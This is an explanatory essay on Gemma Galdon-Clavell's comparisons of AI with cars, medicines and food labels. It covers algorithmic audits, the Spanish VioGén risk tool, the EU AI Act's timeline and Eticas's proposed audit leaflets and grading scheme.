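# Gemma Galdon-Clavell's comparison of AI with cars, medicines and food

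## AI as a car without seatbelts or brakes

Gemma Galdon-Clavell is a Spanish technology policy analyst who argues that AI systems should be checked before they reach people and monitored afterwards, as other risky products are. She took a doctorate on surveillance, security and urban policy, and in 2012 she founded Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. Its non-profit arm works with affected communities to study AI in use, according to Eticas Foundation's *Investigating AI Where It Actually Lives*. A Mozilla profile describes its commercial arm, Eticas.ai, as a venture-backed business that sells software for measuring and monitoring the effects of AI. The OECD's speaker biography, *Gemma Galdon Clavell*, lists the OECD, EU bodies and the UN among those she has advised. In 2022 she co-founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, the profession's first trade association.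 A law that made audits compulsory would bring work to her own company, so her argument needs support beyond her own authority.

An algorithmic audit independently checks an AI system, its data and its effects on people against stated expectations. Galdon-Clavell outlined Eticas's procedure in Project Liberty's *AI audits* (2024). The auditors begin with a "model card", which describes the system's purpose, data sources, training and technical features. They make a first assessment of the risks and list the groups that need protection, based on characteristics such as age, gender, race and religion. Then they let the system run and count its errors. Finally, they look at how people in the organisation use the system's outputs and whether the organisation follows privacy and security law.

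Simple arithmetic can show differences that an average hides. Suppose a hiring filter wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 qualified men and 30 of every 100 qualified women. If men make up nine tenths of the qualified applicants, the overall rate of wrongful rejection is 12 per cent, close to the men's rate, even though the women's rate is three times as high. Bias in this sense is a systematic disadvantage that an AI system's outputs impose on some groups of people.

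Owners of a system often refuse access to it. Eticas then reconstructs the system's behaviour from outside, by interviewing affected people or studying the parts of a website or app that are open to the public, and calls this an external or adversarial audit. It examined VioGén, the Spanish police's tool for scoring the risk of repeated domestic violence, in this way. An external audit is useful for flagging possible problems, but Iliyana Nalbantova, a researcher at Eticas, conceded in Computer Weekly's *Eticas outlines approach to ‘adversarial’ algorithmic auditing* that it can never assess a system completely.

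### The comparison from 2020 onwards

The car comparison goes back at least to an interview with Forbes. Ashoka's *Make Algorithmic Audits As Ubiquitous As Seatbelts* reproduces the central passage, in which Galdon-Clavell speaks of 2020 as the present. She predicts that people will soon look back in disbelief at the use of unaudited algorithms: "It's like selling a car without a seatbelt. It will be unthinkable."

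In September 2021 Galdon-Clavell spoke at a seminar on algorithms and gender organised by Spain's Instituto de las Mujeres, a government body for women's equality. La Marea's *Hasta qué punto necesitamos o queremos usar algoritmos para cambiar el mundo* (2021) quotes her as saying that society has allowed the technology industry an anomalous freedom from accountability, and that the industry should face the same controls as every other field of innovation. The reporter paraphrases her as saying that nobody would think of buying a car without a seatbelt or a limit on its speed, and that nobody makes one. The claim about speed is overstated, because carmakers were still building cars without limiters in 2021, and the EU made speed assistance compulsory in all new cars only in July 2024.

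She gave her fullest version of the comparison on 12 September 2022, in *Actors' views*, an interview with the French think tank Renaissance Numérique. She said that audits are like seatbelts, and that the AI systems of the day were "like cars that would run not only without seatbelts, but also without brakes". She called for every AI system to be audited before it enters the market and comes into use, and for the results to be public. She described audits as only one piece of the regulation that AI needs.

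Galdon-Clavell repeats the comparison in *The AI problem we can’t ignore*, an undated Mozilla interview that introduces her as one of the foundation's 2025 honorees. She describes her work as building "the seatbelts of AI" and hopes people will come to find unaudited AI "as unthinkable as cars without seatbelts or brakes".

Galdon-Clavell's use of the seatbelt comparison changes slightly over these years. In 2022 she compares the audits themselves to seatbelts. In the Mozilla interview, seatbelts stand for the parts that make an innovation safer, which could include whatever a developer repairs after an audit. An audit is closer to a crash test than to a seatbelt, because a seatbelt is part of the car and reduces injury in a crash, while an audit is an inspection that protects nobody until someone acts on the findings. She doesn't say what the brakes correspond to. The best candidate is the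 power to contest a decision, since she told Mozilla that the buyer of a faulty product has recourse while a person wronged by an AI system can do very little.

### The argument in steps

Galdon-Clavell makes the comparison in a sentence or two each time and leaves the reasoning to the listener. Reconstructed, it runs as follows.

1. A society should not let makers sell a product that can seriously harm people unless the product has safeguards and someone has checked them.
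2. It already applies this rule to cars, and nobody regards a car without belts or brakes as a legitimate product.
3. AI systems that sort job applicants, hospital patients or loan requests can also do serious harm, often to people who do not know that a system was involved.
4. These systems reach the market without any comparable check.
5. Nothing about AI justifies the exemption.
6. Therefore an AI system should pass an audit, with public results, before anyone may sell or use it.

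In 2022 Galdon-Clavell told Renaissance Numérique that AI was reaching people "without any kind of oversight", but a few answers later she said that "we already have strict oversight. It's just not being implemented." The remarks are consistent if the first is about practice and the second about the law. But then a critic can ask why one more legal duty would work better than the ones regulators already neglect. Her best reply would be that a general duty to behave well takes effect only when a regulator looks for breaches, whereas a maker who must show an audit before selling has a reason to get one even if no regulator is looking. Someone must still stop sales by makers who skip the audit, but a missing certificate is far easier to spot than a biased model.

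Galdon-Clavell also responds to the worry that safety measures would hold AI back. In the same interview, she said seatbelts are fixes to an innovation that make it "better, more usable". On this view, safety does not compete with innovation, because more people will use a product they can trust. She told Project Liberty that without accountability there is an incentive to make bad and cheap AI, and consumers suffer for it.

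The history of cars only partly supports her. Longreads' *Technology Is as Biased as Its Makers* (2019) recounts how American carmakers treated safety as incompatible with selling cars and lobbied to limit their responsibility for deaths on the road. If safeguards reliably paid for themselves, the companies would have had little reason to resist. It seems that a safeguard can improve the market as a whole while imposing a cost on the first firm to adopt it, which is an argument for making it compulsory for all firms at once. Firms would still have to pay for it, and the expense would weigh more on a small developer than a large one. Nalbantova told Computer Weekly that Eticas recommends an internal audit at least once a year and ideally twice. Galdon-Clavell's demand in 2022 covered "any AI system", which, read literally, includes a spam filter as well as a tool that screens job applicants.

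### How governments came to check cars

Cars were sold for decades before manufacturers had to fit seatbelts. Ford launched the Model T in 1908. The US Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and the first federal standards required seatbelts in new passenger cars from 1 January 1968. Many drivers still left them unfastened, and no American state required adults to wear them until New York did in 1984. People thus accepted cars without seatbelts for sixty years. This history fits the 2020 version of the comparison, which predicts a change of attitude. It fits less well with the suggestion that AI enjoys a freedom no other industry has had, since the car industry had the same freedom for longer.

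According to Longreads, people in those decades generally blamed a crash entirely on the driver. Galdon-Clavell sees the reverse with AI, where officials escape responsibility by blaming the machine. In both cases, people overlook the product's maker.

The United States and the EU, the two largest Western car markets, now check cars differently. In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no agency approves them before sale. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, tests some cars that it buys on the open market and can order a recall. In the EU, under Regulation 2018/858, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker may sell it, based on tests that the authority or a designated technical service carries out or witnesses. Anyone who wants AI "treated like cars" therefore has to say which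 system they mean. Galdon-Clavell's demand for an audit before sale is much closer to the European one. Publishing the results goes beyond both systems and resembles the star ratings that crash-testing programmes such as Euro NCAP publish for buyers.

Neither model catches everything. Longreads quotes the journalist Mark Dowie's charge that Ford knew its Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, was a "firetrap", and that it settled damage suits while lobbying against safety standards. A check before sale finds only the faults that the rules require examiners to look for, and when the Pinto went on sale, American law had no standard for the fuel leaks after rear-end collisions that made the car notorious.

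Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the higher emissions in 2014 by measuring the exhaust on the open road, without Volkswagen's help. Eticas would call this an external audit. The case supports a lesson that Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) drew from fields other than AI in *Outsider Oversight*. They argued that accountability depends on third parties who can take part effectively, and that policy on algorithms had neglected them.

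Crash tests also follow an agreed method, which AI audits largely lack. A car hits a specified barrier at a specified speed, and instruments in the dummy record forces that must stay below fixed limits, so two laboratories should get much the same result. Auditors of a hiring filter have to choose which groups to compare, which errors to count and how large a gap is acceptable, and reasonable people choose differently. Galdon-Clavell acknowledged the problem in 2022, when she complained that no standards existed for "what it means to do things well". Until such standards exist, a poor system could pass a compulsory audit. This danger is known as audit-washing and is the subject of the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*.

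An AI system is also harder than a seatbelt to certify once and for all, because a seatbelt that works in one city will work in another. At the 2021 seminar, Galdon-Clavell said that one cannot use the same algorithm to measure the efficiency of supermarket staff and to serve a court or a school. The same limit must apply to an audit result, which describes a system in one setting. The result may also become outdated. When Eticas audited TikTok, it found the app slower to pick up users' political interests than two earlier investigations had, and it suggested that the company had adjusted the algorithm in the meantime.

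### The opposite lesson from the same history

Some people conclude that the long delay before seatbelts was unavoidable. In his blog post *Governing wildfires*, the American patient advocate e-Patient Dave (2024) recalls saying on a conference panel about AI in medicine that society would never have got anywhere if it had banned cars until they had turn signals, windscreen wipers, stoplights, guard rails and anti-lock brakes. People had to gain experience, he said, to learn what was needed.

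One of his readers objected, asking how he would feel if a relative had died in the years before traffic laws. The reader wanted patients and consumers, as well as companies, to design the guard rails. He agreed, and replied that people talk about guard rails today because of what happened to those who had none. Another reader pointed out that AI users often can't see what information went in or how the system processed it, so they struggle to judge the output. This matters to the analogy because people can learn from using a technology only if someone notices its failures. A car crash leaves wreckage and a police report, but an applicant rejected by a biased filter usually learns only that someone else got the job. People might therefore learn much less from fifty years of unaudited hiring software than they did from fifty years of driving without seatbelts.

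Galdon-Clavell can accept much of the objection. She does not ask for a halt until AI is perfect, and much of what an audit would measure is already familiar. Employers, lenders and police forces discriminated long before they used software, so auditors don't need to see more people harmed to know that error rates by sex or ethnicity are worth checking. Eticas also learns from experience by investigating systems in use and repeating its audits.

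Her position is weaker on harms that nobody has yet thought of. An examiner in 1908 could not have written the standard for anti-lock brakes, and an audit before launch cannot test for an effect that only appears when millions of people use a system together. Finding these harms requires post-market monitoring, the continued measurement of a product's effects once people are using it. The seatbelt comparison leaves out this half of her programme, because seatbelts are installed before the car is sold.

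### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the law that comes closest to what she demands. It bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are standalone systems used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Others are components of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Vehicle-approval rules largely govern AI inside cars.

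Before sale, the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) must set up a risk management process, examine the training data for possible biases, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. The system must also be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. The provider then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements. After sale, the provider must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and report serious incidents to the authorities, including breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

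Under the Act, providers assess their own systems in nearly all the stand-alone categories, including hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, with no outside body involved. Makers of biometric systems may do this only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise, they need an outside body. AI built into a regulated product goes through the procedure for that product, which for many medical devices requires an outside examiner. The provider of a hiring filter therefore assesses its own product, roughly as a carmaker does under American law.

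None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these became Regulation 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, as confirmed in the Council's announcement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. A private company's system already on the market by then stays outside the duties until its design changes significantly, just as the American seat belt rule of 1968 covered only new cars.

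The Act is narrower than what Galdon-Clavell asked for in 2022. It covers high-risk systems where she wanted all of them, and it mostly relies on makers to assess their own systems. It is unclear how far she would object to self-assessment, since her sentence about audits before market entry does not specify the auditor, and Computer Weekly describes Eticas as usually favouring internal audits that organisations conduct themselves. The difference is sharper on publicity. Providers must register most stand-alone systems in a public EU database, with instructions for use that state the expected accuracy, but they do not have to give the public a copy of the assessment. Entries for police and migration systems go into a section closed to the public. A tool that estimates a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, as VioGén does, falls into a high-risk category where the maker does its own assessment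 and the public cannot read the entry.

She criticised the Act while it was still a draft. She told Renaissance Numérique that sorting systems into high, medium and low risk was "problematic" because many systems labelled low-risk were more dangerous than that, and vice versa. She granted that the high-risk class would bring more control over some systems that had been considered harmless. She doubted the requirement of a "human in the loop", since a person who reviews an algorithm's output may reintroduce bias or merely approve what the screen shows. The text also lacked the detail that technical staff would need to implement it.

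Her main complaint was about enforcement. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, already required organisations to justify automated systems and assess their proportionality and impact, but in her experience they did not. In 2024 she told Project Liberty that "the last mile of implementation is where everything fails."

Both her critics and her supporters can find support for their views in the postponement. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to let companies have the standards and guidelines before the requirements bind them, which answers her objection that the law was too vague to apply. The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Update* (2026), and auditors need such data to compare error rates between groups. But for another sixteen months, a company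 may sell a hiring filter in the EU without any conformity assessment, and applicants are protected mainly by equality law and the same privacy rules that she said in 2022 were not being enforced.

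## AI as a new medicine: trials before sale and monitoring after it

The seatbelt comparison covers only what happens before a product goes on sale. Galdon-Clavell also addressed what happens afterwards when she compared AI with medicines in an International Women's Day interview in Fundació Catalunya Europa's *8M*. The interview is undated, but its introduction mentions EU laws from 2024 and the growth of generative AI "over the past two years", so it is probably from March 2026.

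The interviewer asked whether it is enough to regulate AI after it has done harm, or whether software needs checks before release. "We should think of AI like a new medicine," Galdon-Clavell replied. She wanted control while developers build a system, while they test it before sale, and through performance monitoring once it is on the market.

The General Data Protection Regulation relies on control in advance, and in her view it turned compliance into a bureaucratic process led by lawyers rather than technologists. Organisations write impact assessments and appoint people to oversee their algorithms, but the result is "compliance theatre", because nobody controls what the algorithms do once they reach the population. She also thinks that developers often can't know what to fix until a system is in use. People who assess it beforehand miss some risks and guard against others that turn out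 not to be real. Companies catch blunders that hurt their business, such as a lending algorithm that refuses credit to women, but she said they have no incentive to measure long-term harms such as the exclusion of women or the erosion of democracy.

The complaint about paperwork applies less to the medicine model than to impact assessments. An application to sell a new drug can run to more than 100,000 pages, but most of them report what happened when people took the drug, whereas an impact assessment mostly records what an organisation expects to happen.

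### How regulators approve and watch a medicine

A drug company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. If the results are promising, it asks a regulator and an ethics committee for permission to test the compound on people. In phase 1, the company usually gives the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to find a safe dose. In phase 2, it gives the drug to up to several hundred patients. In phase 3, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, normally assigning them to groups at random. The regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) then weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for a stated use. American law has required evidence of safety since 1938 and evidence that the drug works since 1962.

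Even large trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one user in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. After approval, companies must therefore pass reports of suspected side effects to regulators, who can demand new studies, change the instructions, restrict the drug's use or withdraw it. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Reports from individual doctors could hardly have established this, because many older patients have heart attacks anyway.

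Galdon-Clavell does not say what the parts of drug regulation correspond to in AI. A trial might begin with the developer comparing the system's predictions with known outcomes in past records. Next could come a silent run, in which the system scores live cases but nobody sees the scores. The trial could end with a pilot that compares offices using the system with similar offices working without it. Only the pilot tests the system's full effect, because that depends on what staff do with the output.

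The closest equivalent of a dose is the weight an output carries in a decision. The dose is small when an official can ignore a score and large when a rejection is automatic. A side effect is a harm that comes with the intended effect, such as more errors for one group or a reluctance to ask for help. Proof of benefit would mean that people fare better with the system than under the previous way of deciding. Accurate predictions do not prove this, because a correct prediction helps people only if someone acts on it. The owner can withdraw a system by switching it off in a day, which is faster than removing a drug from pharmacies, but staff then need another way to decide.

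### VioGén and its trials

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes how it worked fifteen years later. When a woman reported violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer recorded which of 35 risk indicators were present. The software weighted the indicators, added them up and assigned one of five risk levels: "unappreciated", low, medium, high or extreme. The level determined how much police protection she received and how soon the police had to reassess her case, which ranged from within three days for extreme risk to within 60 days for low risk. Officers could raise the level but not lower it. Research from 2014 found that they left it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases, so the software strongly influenced the protection women received even though the ministry regarded its score as a recommendation.

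The developers tested an earlier version of the questionnaire on 3,907 women who went to the police between September and December 2015, and followed their cases until the end of April 2016. They used 60 per cent of the sample to build the model and the rest to check it. The trial could show whether the scores predicted new violence, but not whether women were safer because the police used them.

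The sample was also far too small to study killings, the worst outcome. Eticas cites 70,723 police reports and 21 killings in the first half of 2021. At that ratio, 3,907 cases would include about one killing, and quite possibly none, since most of the women killed had never gone to the police.

In 2019 the ministry added a second scale for the risk of homicide. According to its developers, the scale flagged 84 per cent of the cases that ended in a killing and did not flag 60 per cent of the others. But killings are so rare that almost every warning is a false alarm. If 30 of 100,000 reports ended in a killing, a scale with those rates would flag about 25 of the victims and some 40,000 other women. So many warnings give the police little help in deciding whom to protect first. In the region of Navarre, 1,025 of the 1,956 active cases in February 2025 carried the "special relevance" label,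 which marks a risk of lethal violence (Spanish Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025).

Benefit is even harder to prove. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that VioGén has, overall, reduced repeat attacks, but Spain also changed its laws and policing while the system was in use. Researchers cited by Eticas ruled out a control group on legal, ethical and social grounds. Comparing scores with later attacks doesn't solve the problem, because a high score brings protection, and if that protection prevents an attack, the score looks wrong. A more practical test would be to introduce a new version in some provinces before others and compare the rates of repeat violence.

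### What Eticas did and found

Eticas asked the ministry for information in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress helped. It offered to do a free, confidential internal audit, but the audit never took place. Galdon-Clavell told Renaissance Numérique that she kept seeing reports of women who suffered new violence after a "low-risk" score. She wanted to know whether the system was at fault, whether these cases were exceptions, or whether nobody could have predicted them. In 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of survivors, and published it on 8 March 2022.

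An interviewer spoke by phone to 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021, and seven lawyers answered an online survey. More than 80 per cent of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had to answer it in shock, straight after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. About a third never learned their risk level. Overall, 48 per cent judged the experience negatively, 32 per cent gave a mixed verdict and 19 per cent were positive. Eticas found the women through the survivors' network and warned against generalising from such a small group.

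For the statistical part, Eticas asked for VioGén's own data but did not get it. It instead used public court records of women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019 in the regions where VioGén operates. Of these women, 126 (27 per cent) had previously gone to the police. Courts had granted some form of protection to 55 of them and none to the other 71. Eticas counted the 71 unprotected women as cases VioGén had missed, which gives a recall (the share of real cases that a system detects) of 55 out of 126, or 44 per cent. Recall was 48 per cent for women with children and 29 per cent for women without. Eticas concluded that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to women without children.

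The data do not support such a firm conclusion. The records contained no VioGén scores, and Eticas acknowledges that they reflect judges' decisions as well as the algorithm. Only 21 of the women had no children, and in a group that small, chance alone would produce a gap this wide at least one time in ten. The sample also leaves out every woman who survived because she was protected, so a recall of 44 per cent is little evidence of how often the system detects danger. The result is still a good reason to examine the ministry's own data.

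According to their published work, VioGén's developers set the boundaries between risk levels partly by the resources available for protection. Eticas inferred that the system gives only as many "extreme" scores as the police can afford. That may be an overstatement, since the number of women rated medium or higher rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021. But a woman told that her risk is low would not guess that police budgets had influenced the rating.

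### The ministry's response and the new system

The ministry's position became public through a dispute over Eticas's November 2022 request for VioGén's technical specification, anonymised data and any audits or impact assessments. *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), a ruling by Spain's transparency authority, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, records the ministry's replies. The ministry said that VioGén contained no AI, only a "mere algorithm" of a kind in use since the nineteenth century, and that the legal duty to audit automated decisions did not apply. It had not carried out a data-protection impact assessment, arguing that the duty covered only new or modified processing and that VioGén dated from 2007. It also said it could not judge the scientific reliability of the results of the "supposed" external audit.

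The authority ordered the ministry to hand over the specification. It could not order the release of assessments that did not exist, and it did not decide whether the law had required them. By then the main opposition party, Partido Popular, had also taken up the issue. Its *Ana Vázquez insta al Gobierno a realizar una auditoría externa* (2023) called on the government to commission an external audit.

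Police have used a replacement, VioGén 2, since October 2024, and a new protocol for it took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Spanish Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). VioGén 2 has additional risk indicators and recalibrated algorithms. The protocol abolishes the "unappreciated" level, so every woman is now rated at least low risk. Police also wait longer before reassessing the most serious cases, so that the risk level does not fall too abruptly.

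Some of these changes address criticisms in the audit, which objected to nearly half of active cases being labelled "unappreciated", but it is unclear whether the audit caused them. The record of the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of parliament, shows that the official responsible for VioGén was already describing plans for VioGén 2 on 21 March 2022, less than two weeks after Eticas published the audit. A new label also does not protect women unless the police do more for those who receive it.

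### Which failures a trial could have caught

At the same hearing, a member of parliament raised the death of Lobna Hemid. Hemid had reported her husband on 19 January 2022, and VioGén rated her risk as low. He killed her on 2 March. The member asked which part of the protection had failed. One death cannot show whether the algorithm was at fault, since even a good predictor misses some cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* raises the possibility that the program systematically underestimates risk. Checking this would require monitoring all the women with low scores, not only those whose deaths reach the newspapers.

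A check before launch could have caught several other faults. A pilot with a few dozen women would probably have shown that the questions were confusing and that asking them straight after an attack was a problem. The developers could have used the 3,907 cases from 2015 to compare error rates by age, nationality and whether a woman had children, at least for repeat violence. An examiner who read the design would have noticed that the risk levels depended on resources.

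Officers' deference to the score, by contrast, depends on working conditions. Eticas cites research suggesting that police relied on the score even more when the pandemic increased their workload. Galdon-Clavell proposed to Renaissance Numérique that officers should have to justify accepting a score as well as changing it, so that agreeing is no longer the easy option. Only monitoring could show whether they then think harder or just paste in a standard sentence. Monitoring is also the only way to see how the score affects women's trust in the police. One lawyer told Eticas that women feel deceived when a low score suggests that the police don't believe them, and a woman who feels this way may not return after the next attack.

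Neither kind of check would have helped the 73 per cent of victims who had never gone to the police, because those victims had no scores to examine.

### Objections to the medicine model

In its long study of the comparison, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, calls an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor". Many parties work on an AI system between the first model and the final product, and drug-style checks work much better on a finished application with a definite use than on a general-purpose model. Galdon-Clavell can accept this, since VioGén and hiring filters are finished applications.

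AI Now also found no consensus on what counts as efficacy for AI. A drug company names a disease and an outcome, such as fewer strokes. An employer may value a hiring filter because it is fast, while applicants care whether it chooses fairly. The best answer is AI Now's own proposal to make developers state the benefit they promise and then produce evidence of it. For VioGén, the obvious measure is fewer repeat attacks. This standard is stricter than the one Galdon-Clavell usually describes, since her audits look mainly for errors and harms. A hiring filter that chose at random could pass a test for bias, but it would fail this standard, just as a drug that did no better than a placebo would normally be refused approval.

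According to the AI Now Institute, the FDA has the most power before it approves a drug, when a company cannot sell without its consent, and much less once the drug is on the market. This is awkward for Galdon-Clavell, who puts great weight on monitoring after sale. One solution would be to let an AI system's approval expire unless its owner supplies monitoring results, which would give companies the incentive she says they lack.

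In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the American law professor Margot Kaminski questions treating AI's harms as risks. She argues that risk regulation tends to fix a technology so that people can use it, when sometimes they should not use it at all. She adds that it works badly for harms that are hard to count, makes policy decisions look technical and rarely compensates the injured. VioGén supports her point about policy decisions. The version tested in 2015 separated low from medium risk at a score of 21.886, a scientific-looking number that reflects a decision about how many women the police would protect.

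The difficulty is greater where rights are at stake. A regulator may approve a drug that injures a few patients because it helps many more, but the police cannot justify neglecting one group of women because others benefit. Patients can also refuse a drug, whereas the ministry told Eticas, according to a ruling by the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, that consent is not VioGén's legal basis for processing personal data.

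Drug approval answers part of this criticism, because a regulator can refuse a product outright. Interviews like those in the VioGén audit can also reveal harms that don't show up in error rates. But neither gives a woman the right to challenge her score or claim compensation. Galdon-Clavell accepts that those rights require separate laws alongside audits.

Developers can change software overnight, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after approval. The government says it modified VioGén "on numerous occasions" before replacing it, yet the ministry treated it as a system from 2007 when explaining why it had no impact assessment. Medical devices are a better precedent than drugs. Since 2022, American law has allowed device makers to submit a plan for future changes. If the FDA approves the plan, they can make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes need a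 new review. Under such a rule, the Spanish police could connect VioGén to another database without delay, but new weights or thresholds would require another trial. VioGén 2 went through seven months of testing in police stations. The Spanish Ministry of Territorial Policy says the recalibrated algorithms reduce the risk of error, but its announcement gives no figures.

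## Food labels and medicine leaflets as models for audit results

An audit produces a long technical report that few people outside the company and the regulator will read. Galdon-Clavell has used the short public summaries on food packets and medicine boxes as models for publishing the findings.

She has also compared AI with food directly. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), she and her Eticas colleague Rubén González Sendino criticised audits that measure only a hiring model's scores, likening this to "analyzing one ingredient to assess whether a final dish is safe and tasty". A model may rank men and women evenly, but interviewers and managers still decide who gets the job. Otherwise, her food comparison is based on the labels she has designed.

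### Three reports for Europe's privacy regulators

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The Board's expert programme commissioned three reports on auditing AI from Galdon-Clavell, at the initiative of the Spanish regulator. She completed the project in February 2023, and the Board published the reports in mid-2024. On its project page, *AI Auditing*, the Board warns that the reports do not necessarily reflect its official position.

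Her *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023) sets out a method for auditors and for regulators' inspectors. As in Eticas's other audits, the process starts from a model card. The auditor records which supporting documents exist, maps how the system fits into the organisation's decisions and looks for bias at three stages. Pre-processing covers collecting and preparing training data, which may reflect past discrimination. In-processing covers running the model. Post-processing covers what people do with the output, including the habit of accepting whatever the computer suggests.

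The auditor examines the training data and compares how often each protected group receives an outcome. If a system selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the "risk difference" is 6 percentage points and the "risk ratio" is 24/30, or 0.8. The checklist gives no grade or pass mark. The auditor raises any disparity with the developers, then writes an internal report with proposed fixes, followed by a public report. Follow-up audits check whether the developers have kept testing.

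*Proposal for Algo-scores* (2023) proposes a label for the public. One model for it was the Nutri-Score, a voluntary label that grades food from A to E. In the version Galdon-Clavell describes, a food gets up to 10 points each for energy, sugar, saturated fat and salt, and up to 5 each for contents such as fibre and protein. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the score, and lower is better. A cereal with 10 points in the first total and 8 in the second scores 2 and gets a B, but it would get a C without the subtraction.

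Galdon-Clavell rejected this arithmetic for AI because it lets good practices make up for bad ones. She preferred the EU's energy label for appliances, which once ran up to A+++. But that label relies on measured electricity use, and AI has no agreed unit like the watt. She therefore proposed raising a system's letter grade as its developer completes tasks and documents in three areas: governance, the model's fairness and performance, and monitoring after launch. Developers could earn up to three pluses for extra effort, such as having an independent auditor verify their information.

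The weakness of this design is that the letter shows which tasks a developer has completed, rather than how the system treats people. A hiring filter that wrongly rejects three times as many women as men could get a good letter if its maker had measured and documented the problem. Since independent verification earns only a plus, the letter could apparently be based on the developer's unverified claims. It is also odd to copy the pluses, which the EU began removing from appliance labels in 2021 because most products were in the top classes and buyers could no longer tell them apart.

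The third report, *Proposal for AI leaflets* (2023), proposes a document modelled on the leaflet in a medicine box. The developer's technical staff fill it in and publish it when they release the system. They state the system's purpose, the uses it was not designed for, where the training data came from, what the algorithm optimises, and its error rates. They also give the rate at which each protected group receives each outcome, and must justify any gap between that rate and the group's share of the population. Other fields cover how to appeal and how many appeals have succeeded.

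The leaflet gives no overall grade. Galdon-Clavell says in one place that it is for a "tech-savvy audience" and in another that it should be accessible to the general public. A leaflet that names the algorithm's objective function will probably serve professional buyers better than job applicants. She acknowledges that leaflets can go out of date quickly, and recommends combining them with audits and testing the format with companies first.

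### The 2026 AI Audit Leaflet

Eticas combined these ideas in its *AI Audit Leaflet*, a working draft dated 12 March 2026 that cites nutrition labels and patient leaflets as its models. An independent auditor now supplies the content. The leaflet copies marked fields from the audit report and grades five areas from A to E: fairness, reliability, privacy, security and governance.

Within each area, the auditor gives every check a severity score from 0 (best) to 5 (worst). The scores come from measurements, counts of things such as completed documents, or the auditor's judgement. The auditor then applies the first rule that fits in the following list.

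| Order | Scores in the area | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least one 5, and at least half the checks at 3 or more | E (systemic failure) |
| 2 | At least one 5, or at least half the checks at 4 or more | D (critical issues) |
| 3 | At least one 4, or at least half the checks at 3 or more | C (moderate issues) |
| 4 | Nothing above 2, and fewer than half the checks at 2 or more | A (no significant issues) |
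| 5 | Anything else | B (minor issues) |

For automated decision systems, such as a hiring filter, auditors grade each of the three stages and then combine the grades. Suppose they run four fairness checks per stage. The training data scores 3, 2, 1 and 1, which makes a B. The model scores 3, 3, 2 and 1, which makes a C because half the scores reach 3. The system in use scores 5, 2, 1 and 1, which makes a D. If A counts as 1 and E as 5, the three grades average 3, so the overall grade is C. A mock-up by Eticas with fictional data shows the same pattern of B, C and D under an overall C.

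Eticas rounds the average of the stage grades towards the worse grade, and a D or E at any stage rules out an overall A or B. But averaging still lets good grades offset bad ones, which Galdon-Clavell rejected in 2023. A system with an A for its training data, an A for its model and an E in actual use averages 2.33, which rounds to C. The leaflet prints the stage grades under the overall letter, but the hurried readers the letter is meant for might miss the E. Eticas could fix this by never letting the overall grade be better than the grade for actual use.

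Language models take a separate path, in which auditors test only the deployed system, including its instructions and any documents it retrieves. A company that rents a model from another firm usually can't inspect the training data. The leaflet reports five metrics:

- Stereotype association: whether the system links traits or jobs to particular groups. Auditors test this with descriptions of people that differ only in, for example, gender.
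- Demographic parity: whether groups receive outcomes at similar rates.
- Factual accuracy: the share of outputs free of invented information.
- Manipulation rate: whether outputs unduly persuade or deceive.
- Prompt sensitivity: how much the answer changes when a user rephrases the question.

Eticas illustrates the need for the second metric with its December 2025 audit of Career Scoops, a careers chatbot for schools. The auditors found no significant differences in the tone of its answers to different groups. They did not check whether it recommended different careers to girls and boys, which matters much more than tone.

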